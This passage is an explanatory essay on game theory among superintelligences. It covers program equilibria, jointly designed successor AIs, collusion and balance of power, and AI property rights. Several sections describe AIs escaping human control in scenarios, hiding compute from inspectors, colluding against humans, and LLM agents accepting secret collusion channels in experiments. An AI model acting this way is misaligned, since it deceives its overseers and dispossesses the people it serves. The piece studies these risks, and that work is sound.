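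Game theorists who study players that can read each other's plans usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players who choose independently both defect.

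In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. He also proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Many deals are therefore possible, including very unequal ones, but the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will make.

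The exact-copy program is fragile because one extra space in the code would end the cooperation, and two AIs from rival companies are unlikely to be identical. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that usually simulates how the other would treat it and does the same. With a small probability, it cooperates without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulating programs cannot sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's result unless they share a source of random numbers.

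*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the test for an exact copy with a mathematical proof about what the other program will do, so the two programs can be quite different. But the method for working out the results assumed agents with unlimited time to search for proofs.

### Trusting agents defect and wary agents cooperate

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study agents that look for proofs about each other's behavior, but only among proofs up to a certain length. Two of their designs are a trusting agent, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, and a wary agent, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

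If the limit on proof length is large enough, two trusting agents both defect and two wary agents both cooperate, though it seems obvious that the trusting pair would get on better. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what two wary agents would do, around 95% guessed wrongly. Most people expect each agent to get stuck reasoning about the other's reasoning about its own reasoning, and so to reach the limit before it finds a proof.

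A version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains why this doesn't happen. Some statements are self-fulfilling, meaning that a proof of the statement would make it true. Roughly, a reasoner that can prove a statement is self-fulfilling can also prove the statement itself. For two wary agents, "both will cooperate" is such a statement, because a short proof of it would lead both to cooperate. So the proof exists, and the agents find it and cooperate. For two trusting agents, the self-fulfilling statement is "both will defect".

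Other designs follow the same pattern. One agent cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation would be matched. Two such agents cooperate with each other, though it might seem likely that each would wait for the other. Another agent tries to avoid exploitation by defecting if it can prove that its cooperation would be met with defection, and two of these defect against each other.

The length of proof an agent can search for also matters. With a limit of ten characters, a trusting agent cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, the trusting agent finds the proof and defects. The wary agent cooperates only with agents whose cooperation it can verify, so it is never exploited. It would not cooperate with an AI whose code was too tangled to verify, even if that AI had good intentions. If many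 agents were wary, AIs would therefore have a reason to make themselves easy to read.

These results do not require certainty. If each of two wary agents cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other will cooperate with at least that probability, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 90% when q is 0.95. But Critch and colleagues could not work out the outcomes of some simple pairings. They conjectured that a wary agent would exploit a trusting one, but had not proved it. If a single game between two short programs can be this hard to predict, we should not be confident in predictions about negotiations between superintelligences.

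Critch and colleagues advise any institution that is about to reveal its inner workings to adopt wary policies first. Otherwise, two organisations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other could become enemies once each can see how the other works.

Real AI systems are very different from these programs. A modern model is mostly a list of numbers that its developers cannot interpret well enough to prove how it will act. Even for short programs, checking every possible proof takes far too long, though Critch and colleagues expect that better search methods would let two wary agents finish on an ordinary computer. Superintelligences might build their successors from parts that are easier to verify, but they would still need to know that the code they had read was the code that was running, and that its owner could not rewrite it later.

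### Building a joint successor

Two AIs that cannot commit themselves to a deal might build a third that is designed to keep it. For example, in AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the leading American and Chinese AIs have both escaped human control without anyone noticing, and both countries are building up enormous arsenals. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Governments believe Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but its real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs, and it has no rival.

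In the scenario, the two sides make the handover safe by replacing their old AIs in stages while each watches the other. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own computers that already run the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's. Suppose each side started with 100 units of computing power and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. The side that broke the deal would have 70 units against 130, and a 35% chance of winning. At 60% complete, its chance would be 20%. The temptation to cheat therefore falls as the handover goes on.

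The designers of a joint successor have to decide how much weight to give each parent's goals. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that narrows the choice. Suppose that both parents and the successor choose between gambles by comparing expected utility, that all three agree on the probabilities, and that the successor prefers one option to another whenever both parents do. The successor must then act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the parents' utilities:

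U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B.

The theorem doesn't determine w, so the parents have to bargain over it, and neither will accept a value that gives it less than it could get by fighting. If each parent's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so that every doubling is worth the same to it, a successor with w = 0.7 gives A 70 units out of 100 and B 30. If both parents instead value every unit equally, the same successor gives A everything, because a unit given to A always adds more to the weighted sum. To split the resources, two such parents would need equal weights and a separate rule that sets the shares, because with equal weights the successor is indifferent between divisions.

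Merging is most attractive when the rivals want different things. If one cares only about resources near the Earth and the other only about distant galaxies, a joint successor can give each nearly everything it wants.

Critch showed in 2017 that when the parents disagree about the facts, a successor that serves both as well as possible, by each parent's own judgment, has to change their weights as evidence comes in. It multiplies each parent's weight by the probability that parent had given to what actually happened. Suppose A is 90% sure that a new type of reactor will work, B is 90% sure that it won't, and they start with equal weights. The weights become 90 to 10 in A's favour if the reactor works, or in B's favour if it fails.

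In effect, the parents have made a bet. With logarithmic utilities, each expects to end up with 82% of the resources on average, so both are glad to sign, although one must get less than it expected. The loser could try to back out of a treaty, but after a full merger it no longer exists as a separate agent that could object. Fearon, following Harsanyi, argues that fully rational agents with the same information should agree on the odds, so AIs that shared all their information might have little to bet on.

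### Why one large AI might be more efficient than two

Rivals might also merge because a single agent would be more productive. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) starts from the fact that larger companies have an advantage in many industries. A larger company can spread its fixed costs over more sales, and a monopoly that merges with its monopoly supplier can stop adding one profit margin on top of another. Suppose one monopoly makes a part at no cost, another sells the finished product, and customers buy 100 − P units at price P. Separately, they charge customers 75 and earn 1,875 between them. If they merge, they charge 50 and earn 2,500, and customers get twice as many units.

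Companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Managers have to monitor employees, employees pursue their own careers, and departments hide information from one another. Wei Dai argues that almost all of these costs come from differences in values. If every worker were an AI that shared the aims of the person in charge, the costs would nearly vanish and companies could grow much larger. Considering only efficiency, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. Some countries might foresee this, put all their productive resources under one AI, and outcompete countries that refused.

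This argument doesn't require agreement about utility functions, since it works for copies of any AI that obeys a single person. Whether it implies a single winner is less clear. If several countries have AI of similar quality, each can reorganise in the same way and none pulls ahead. Size also still has some disadvantages when copies share values, because copies in different places have different information, messages take time, and all the copies have the same flaws. The argument does give separate AIs another reason to merge, particularly if two blocs that each produce 30% of world output could together exceed the half that Davidson considers necessary to outgrow everyone else.

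### What could prevent a merger

An AI can open one copy of itself to inspection and hide another. In AI 2027, the staged handover is supposed to deal with this because computers already running the new AI would help to hunt for hidden data centres, but that works only after most of the replacement is complete. In AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs reach a deal, but Consensus-1 needs chips that can run nothing else, and these take nearly a year to manufacture. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and hope that less than 5% of the total is hidden. With only about 10% running openly, a cheat with a hidden 5% would have about half as much computing power as everyone else combined. Later, inspectors use devices on the servers to confirm that nobody is training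 AI there, and the data centres gradually reopen. If a hidden project can double its capability every month, though, it could advance a long way before the chips are ready.

The two scenarios show how a merger might go, but they are not evidence that one would happen. They come from the same group, and the second borrows Consensus-1 from the first. The second scenario's main author first tried endings without such a deal, and could not tell whether the similar outcome reflected reality or a lack of imagination.

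The power to make binding commitments can itself cause a war. In the earlier example, the prize is 100 and A has a 70% chance of winning it. If B irrevocably commits to fighting unless it gets 39, A does better to accept 61 than to fight for 60. Likewise, if A commits to fighting unless it gets 79, B does better to accept 21 than to fight for 20. Each therefore has a reason to commit first. If both commit before either has read the other's code, their demands total 118 and they fight a war that neither wanted. An AI could protect itself by visibly refusing to reward threats, but this is also a commitment, and it leads to war if the other AI has already made its threat.

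Threats are likely to favour whichever side minds destruction less. In the follow-up scenario, two misaligned AIs would probably lose a war against the United States and its AI, yet they get 75% of the resources in space. Their opponent wants to avoid mass deaths and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything, while the two AIs care little about either concern.

Some goals can't be met by dividing what is at stake. An AI might want to decide the one set of rules that governs everybody, and half of that may be worth nothing to it. Powell shows that a deal can still exist, in the form of a lottery. Suppose the whole prize is worth 100 to each of two AIs, and A wins the lottery with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. They expect 70 and 30. In a war with the same odds, they would expect only 60 and 20, because each would lose 10 by fighting. The loser of the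 lottery might not accept the result, but a joint successor could help by running the lottery and then pursuing only the winner's goal. A lottery doesn't help if the two goals are exact opposites, because whatever one AI loses in a war is then a gain for the other, so avoiding war can't benefit both.

A merger can also give anyone it leaves out a reason to attack first. Suppose three AIs are equally strong, the chance of winning is again proportional to strength, and two of them plan to merge. The third has an even chance against either one alone, but only a one-in-three chance against both. By the same reasoning as before, it may do better to attack one of them before they merge, unless they can make it an offer to join that it trusts. Humans would be in a worse position than the third AI, because they could not verify such an offer or fight very effectively.

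## Whether several superintelligences would keep one another in check

People could not defend themselves against a hostile superintelligence, but other superintelligences might restrain it. If so, a balance of power among AIs could keep humans safe even though nobody could guarantee that any particular AI was aligned.

### The case for many AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support this hope with a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of sharing them. If many AIs survive, about a tenth will share them, so humans will have some powerful advocates. Even unaligned AIs might want humans as allies, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions. They tentatively conclude that a multipolar outcome is safer.

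Developers might also get more than one attempt at alignment. A singleton with the wrong goals could stop anyone from correcting it, but if no AI is that powerful, developers can study what went wrong and improve the next one. With a 10% chance of success each time, five attempts give a 41% chance of at least one success. If each failure taught developers enough to raise the next attempt's chance by ten percentage points, that figure would be 85%. But the failed AIs would still exist, so something would have to contain them, and developers can learn only from failures they notice.

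The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a book on voluntary cooperation, makes a more ambitious case. It treats civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists, made up of people and institutions that solve problems by trading and making requests of one another. It proposes bringing AIs into this system instead of building one AI to replace it. An AI that is a small part of a large economy depends on the other participants, so it has a reason to uphold the rules whatever its ultimate goals are. The model is the US Constitution, which sets institutions against one another and accepts slower government in return for protection against tyranny. If no AI seems likely to take over, nuclear powers also have less reason to attack a leading project.

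The Foresight Institute acknowledges that voluntary cooperation could break down if one entity became nearly as large as the rest of the world. It also assumes that computer security and mutual surveillance will stop anyone from gaining much by force. These conditions would be hard to meet, and the Institute's chapter is more convincing about how such a world would work than about how to reach it. The Institute attributes people's cruelty to animals to the lack of a framework for voluntary dealings between species, and hopes that we can set one up with AIs in time. But animals cannot make us accept such a framework, and we might not be able to make superintelligences accept one either.

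The engineer Eric Drexler proposed using many specialised AI services instead of powerful agents. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for taking decentralised futures more seriously, summarises his idea, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does one kind of task, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so AI research can speed up without a single agent in charge. A translation service with no long-term goals has little reason to join an alliance against humans.

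But customers also want agents that can pursue a goal for weeks without help, and according to the essay, developers are on course to build more of them. A company could also connect many narrow services into a system that behaves like one agent. The essay suggests that this may not matter if developers place such systems among checks and balances early, but safety then depends again on whether AIs would check one another.

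### Ten chances or one

The 10% thought experiment works best if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten would share any flaw in their training, they are either all aligned or all misaligned, and the chance stays at 10%. If these two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is about 38%.

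One aligned AI may not be enough to keep the others in check. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, and the outcome depends heavily on how many that is.

| Aligned AIs needed to protect humans | Chance with ten independent AIs | Chance if all ten succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

Independence therefore helps only if one or two aligned AIs out of ten can protect everybody. If humans need three or more on their side, they would do better with a single AI, or with ten that are either all aligned or all misaligned. The effect is stronger with more AIs, because the aligned share tends to be closer to 10%. This is good for humans if a tenth is enough to protect them, but very bad if half are needed.

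### How alike today's models are

Current language models make the same mistakes to a large extent, though nobody can measure whether future superintelligences would share flaws in their goals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

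Kim and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the thought experiment. They had 20 models screen job applicants, with each model offering interviews to its top quarter. If the models had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. In fact about 20% were, which is roughly the share that would have been rejected by all of five or six models choosing independently at random. Any sensible employer would presumably have rejected some of those applicants, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the agreement is error.

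Different models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The correlation between each pair's errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. The suggested causes are that all three models learned from much of the same internet text, were adjusted in similar ways using human feedback, and have the same basic architecture. Some models may have seen the answers to a few questions in training, which would distort the figures.

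Developers' aims also overlap. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of documents from the main developers, found that they all define alignment in terms of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, a framework that dates from 2021. If that framework or the usual way of training for it has a serious flaw, systems from several developers could share that flaw.

How surprising this similarity is depends on how often independent models would have agreed anyway. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can fall almost to zero when the analyst chooses a different baseline. Two people who have never met may give the same wrong answer to a trick question because it is designed to make that answer tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally tempting.

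That objection weakens the claim that models are unusually alike, but it doesn't show that they fail independently. If every AI makes the same mistake, it matters little to humans whether the training data or the problem itself caused it. A bigger gap in the evidence is that models could share wrong answers in an exam without sharing wrong goals. Still, a few companies build these systems with similar methods, so independent rolls of a die are a poor model of them, and 65% looks too high for ten AIs that each have a 10% chance.

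### What one aligned AI could do

Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, only one is aligned, and the other nine unite against it. The conflict formula used earlier gives the aligned AI a 10% chance of winning if chances are proportional to strength (m = 1), and about a 0.1% chance if strength counts for more (m = 3).

The other nine might not unite, and a small power can matter a lot when larger ones are divided. If two hostile blocs each have 45% of the world's power and an aligned AI has 10%, each bloc needs the AI's support to get a majority, and the AI can ask them to leave humans alone in return. If the blocs have 60% and 30%, the larger one can ignore it.

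An aligned AI would also have a handicap that its rivals lack. It would have to keep fragile people alive, so an opponent could threaten them to extract concessions. It might refuse to use weapons that would kill bystanders. How well it could protect people would depend on what it controlled. An AI in charge of the power supply or the chip factories could protect them far better than one that ran a shopping service.

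### Collusion against humans

Unaligned AIs could reach agreements with one another that harm humans. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares the situation to a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the children's treasure.

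For example, suppose that humans own 20% of the world's resources and ten AIs own 8% each. If the AIs took the human share and divided it equally, each would gain 2%. Humans could offer 3% to any AI that revealed the plot. But that AI would have to believe that humans could still pay and that the other nine AIs would not punish it. Both become harder to believe as the AIs grow stronger.

If people were using unaligned AIs to help build an aligned superintelligence, those AIs could be most tempted to take control of the future when the project seemed about to succeed, because they might see that as their last chance.

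One reply is that colluding AIs have to agree on how to divide the gains, and each may fear that the rest will turn on it next, as in Davidson's example of blocs that keep shrinking. An aligned AI among them could also warn people. These obstacles to collusion would be smaller if AIs could verify one another's promises by reading each other's code.

The supplement also argues that if you can't get one AI to do good work, adding more is unlikely to help. This seems too strong. If two AIs each miss 30% of the dangerous plans they review, and their misses are independent, only 9% get past both. If they miss the same plans, 30% do. So the value of a second AI depends on how different it is from the first, and on whether it would report what it finds.

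### Experiments with colluding agents

Current models are willing to form secret alliances in some settings. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models an advantage in two four-player games. One was a card game that rewards bluffing, and in the other, players harvested apples and had to keep a shared river clean. A model could choose one other player and, if that player agreed, get either a private channel between them or a secret strategic hint for the two of them. The models were told that this was unfair to the other players.

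Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually picked Claude as their partner for the hint, so its refusals stopped 97% of GPT-4.1's hint alliances and 95% of DeepSeek-R1's. A single trustworthy AI might provide this sort of protection, but it worked here only because those two models kept choosing Claude.

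Acceptance also depended on the wording. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. A version that raised ethical concerns cut acceptance to between 0% and 16% among the larger models. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were similarly sensitive to wording. Models from several companies changed their behaviour in much the same way, which is some evidence that their dispositions are correlated as well as their errors.

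Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play using the tools. In the card game, players with a private channel challenged others' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. About three-quarters of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other. However, the losers were other AIs, and the rules rewarded winning. When the instructions no longer told players to maximise their survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel.

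*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion among agents that were supposed to cooperate. The agents scheduled meetings, assigned software jobs or arranged hospital transfers, and two of them got a private channel with no suggestion that they should misuse it. In 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair did better relative to the other agents than in a control group without the channel. This is weak evidence of collusion, because if the channel had no effect and the differences were random, 11 or more models would show an advantage about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, 15 models showed an advantage, and 15 or more would do so by chance only about 1% of the time.

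Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the hospital test, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims much more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. Most teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results provide little evidence about alliances between different companies' AIs. The design also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

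AI models have also colluded outside games designed to test for it. In the July 2026 hacking incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI models that were meant to work separately cooperated without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Damage from conflict

AIs that failed to collude might fight, and humanity could become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty". They accept that if such conflict were persistent, people might be safer taking one gamble on a single AI. Suppose ten AIs give humanity a 65% chance of a good start, but each later year carries a 1% chance of a war that kills everyone. After 187 years, humanity's overall chance of survival falls below the 10% it had with a single AI. If the risk is 5% a year, this takes 37 years. The comparison favors the single AI by assuming that, if aligned, it would stay safe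 forever.

More AIs also mean more potential attackers. If each AI has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1% with ten independent AIs and 9.5% with a hundred. A large population is likely to include a reckless AI as well as an aligned one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* counts the spread of dangerous technology among the main risks of a multipolar world. It also describes the risks of concentrating power, including permanent rule under the wrong values and a struggle for the top position that favours ruthless people, and concludes that the two sets of risks are hard to compare.

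AIs may be able to avoid war if they have good ways of making deals. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. All the models defected in a single round with no further rules. This fits 2025 research, cited in the paper, which found that models trained to reason cooperated less than others.

They then added four kinds of rule:

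- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners but can see each partner's history.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them, and they know its policy in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree that certain moves will trigger payments.

Contracts and mediation worked best. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the victim 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, while cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of nothing, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Repetition worked much less well when players faced a variety of opponents.

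In the experiment, the software that ran the games enforced the contracts. Superintelligences would need an enforcer that none of them could corrupt or overpower, or some way of binding themselves. The ability to make binding agreements would also help them collude. A safe balance of power would therefore require AIs that cooperate well enough to avoid wars but not well enough to agree to dispossess humans. Contracts could make both kinds of agreement easier, unless humans or their allies had a say in which contracts were enforceable.

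### Selection for the fastest growers

Even a peaceful world of many AIs might gradually become worse for humans. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, including AIs. Species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, so the most successful AIs may be those that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. By this definition, an AI that helps people build a more capable but less understandable successor would be selfish.

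The argument is strongest when caring for humans takes more resources as the AI grows. Suppose two AIs start out equal and each can double its resources every year by reinvesting everything it produces. One does so, while the other uses a tenth of its output to care for people and grows by 90% a year. After 50 years the first is 13 times as large as the second, which has only 7% of their combined resources.

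But keeping people alive and comfortable might take a roughly fixed amount of resources. If the caring AI devotes a tenth of its first year's output to humans and the same amount every year after that, this soon becomes a trivial share of its output. It ends up about 90% as large as its rival and falls no further behind. An AI that wants to help humans could also expand as fast as possible first and be generous later, though people would have to survive until then. Selection would then do little to remove concern for humans, provided that tiny differences in growth didn't decide the competition.

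As long as customers and companies decide which models to copy, selection favors the traits they will pay for, including helpfulness. Hendrycks's argument is stronger once AIs control their own resources and make their own copies.

Selection can even favour cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, cooperation increased under their four kinds of rule. This partly answers the worry about a race to the bottom, but every player in those games could help or hurt the others. Humans might eventually be unable to help or hurt AIs, in which case an AI would lose nothing by ignoring them.

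The AIs could agree to limit how fast any of them expands. To stop selection altogether, the agreement would have to bind every AI, including new ones and any that wanted to leave, and an authority strong enough to guarantee that would be a singleton.

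## Whether property and law among AIs would protect humans

Weaker people usually rely on law for protection, not on a balance of force. A retired person can own a house in a country full of younger, stronger and cleverer people, and hardly anyone tries to take it. If superintelligences needed property and contracts to deal with one another, the same rules might let humans keep what they own, even if no AI cared about humans.

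### The case for relying on law

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares choosing what future robots should be like with choosing a country to live in. Someone who had to emigrate would look for good trading partners and protection from theft, and would care much less about how the locals answer surveys about their values. Hanson argues that while robots are about as capable as people, we should want them to be able and law-abiding. Once they are vastly more capable, we would be like retirees with few skills to sell, and would mainly need them to respect our property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings today could support many descendants if property stays secure.

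Hanson adds the condition that the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with us. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive Assadi gives a reason they might. If a coalition of AIs took everything humans own, each member would have to wonder whether it was next, much as members of Davidson's trading blocs might. Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution to seize it, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards, and people who fear losing what they produce stop working and investing.

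On this view, humans don't have to be useful to be protected, because robbing owners who do no work weakens a rule on which everyone else depends. *Against Coercion* (2026) likewise expects AIs to value legal ownership of their own weights and computers partly as protection from one another. An AI might also have reason to protect weaker owners because newer models will probably surpass it, and it may want a rule that lets outdated minds keep their savings.

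The existing legal system also has the advantage of already being in place. If AIs enter the economy gradually, they will own shares in the same companies as humans, lend to the same banks and appear in the same land registers. To exclude humans, they would have to separate their holdings from those of humans and agree on a new legal system. Assadi expects a long period of mixed human and AI organisations, because AIs surpass people at some tasks well before others.

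### Trade as an alternative to war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that conflict between humans and AIs is more likely because AIs cannot own anything today. A developer may legally switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the developer's, and the police and courts would back the developer. The AI therefore has a reason to disempower humans before they act. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, where shutting the AI down counts as a human "attack".

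| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A peace contract would not help either, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. A legal right not to be switched off is similarly weak, because it benefits the AI but disadvantages humans, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it when that suited them.

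Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. In their model, each side gets 3 from every round of trade, so after 1,667 rounds each has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

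The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If a side values each round 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of 3s is worth 5,000. With any larger discount, no number of rounds adds up to 5,000. If there is one round a day, this limit is about 20% a year, which a patient AI could easily meet. If there is one a month, the limit is only 0.7% a year. The chance that trade will end for some other reason also counts towards the discount. Trade could continue despite a larger discount if the gains from each round kept growing, as Salib and Goldstein expect.

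Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to believe the other will trade too. If lasting trade is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. If trade is worth 6,000, it needs to be 50% sure, and if trade is worth 10,000, only 17%. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help each side see what the other intends. Humans would signal that they prefer trade by giving AIs enforceable rights.

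There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. But in these cases each side could still hurt the other and had something the other wanted.

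### What humans could still sell

Salib and Goldstein's argument covers AIs of what they call moderate power, which might lose a war against humans and would suffer losses even if they won. If the first AI to be considered for rights could defeat humans with almost no losses, they write, "We are dead either way." They do not assume that every superintelligence would be so strong. To keep AIs from becoming that strong, Salib and Goldstein would deny them the rights to improve themselves, to copy themselves and to keep their activities private. Enforcing those limits would be hard, because each restricts something that makes an AI more competitive.

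Humans also need something to offer after AIs surpass them at every task. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage would give them something. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant, because she would lose $500 in fees by doing the work herself. In the same way, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and that never has enough chips might pay people to maintain its servers so it can use every chip for mathematics.

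This works if the resource that limits the AI is one that people don't use. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself if that took less energy than having a person do it. It would also have a reason to take over the power supply. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI could solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But an AI short of chips can also build more, and the factories and power plants for them need land and energy. An AI with unlimited uses for computing would probably keep expanding until it ran short of something that people need too.

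Comparative advantage implies that some exchange between humans and AIs would benefit both, but people might not earn enough from it to live on.

The economist Alex Imas, interviewed in Patel's *What remains scarce after AGI?*, expects services to stay scarce when customers care that a human provides them. Ballet might be an example. People could then keep employing one another, but this would protect them from AIs only if AIs also wanted such services. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer humans for some tasks.

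If both sides could foresee when human work would stop being useful, trade might fail long before then. In the last round an attack is worth 5,000 and a trade only 3, so both sides would attack. Knowing this, each would do better to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every round before that. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation in their model requires a game with no fixed end. Uncertainty about the date would help sustain trade, but an AI that was improving quickly might be able to estimate the date fairly well.

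In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about AIs that humans cannot punish. If several AIs compete for what people produce, one that steals too much will drive people to its rivals. A single AI that nobody can escape still has a reason to leave people enough to keep producing, as a sensible dictator would. If an AI has no long-term interest in humanity, people could refuse to produce more than they need unless it paid in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that humans can neither punish nor escape.

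But an AI may have better uses for what humans own. Suppose people on some land produce 100 units a year and an AI takes half. If it could produce 60 units a year from the same land without them, it would gain by removing them, however patient it was. Even where Thompson's argument works, people may survive but lack secure property. A feudal lord had good reasons not to starve his serfs, but he still took much of what they grew.

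### Hens' eggs and a city ruled by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could respect one another's property while ignoring ours. Someone who watches a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will steal from his neighbours. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI that saw another take human property would likewise not expect to be the next victim. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's possessions alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could do little to resist. AIs that could inspect one another's minds also wouldn't have to guess from past behaviour who was trustworthy.

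Hens, however, have never legally owned anything, so nobody had to break or change a rule to take their eggs. Humans would start out owning almost everything, including the computers on which the AIs run. Yudkowsky and Soares's second comparison allows for this by imagining a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The laws also require people to obey the mice, who make decisions by running across options on a board. Nobody could say exactly when or how this arrangement would end, but it is safe to predict that the people would soon have nearly all the power.

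Humans, unlike mice, could notice a theft and hire a lawyer, so a closer comparison might be a child who inherits a large company. The child can't run or defend the company, and the trustees who manage it could steal from it. This arrangement works fairly well because other adults, with nothing to gain from the theft, are willing and able to punish dishonest trustees. If superintelligences managed humanity's property, only other superintelligences could punish dishonest ones. They might do so if they wanted trustworthy managers for their own property, but not if they could tell in advance that a manager who robbed humans would never rob them.

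### The price of redrawing the line

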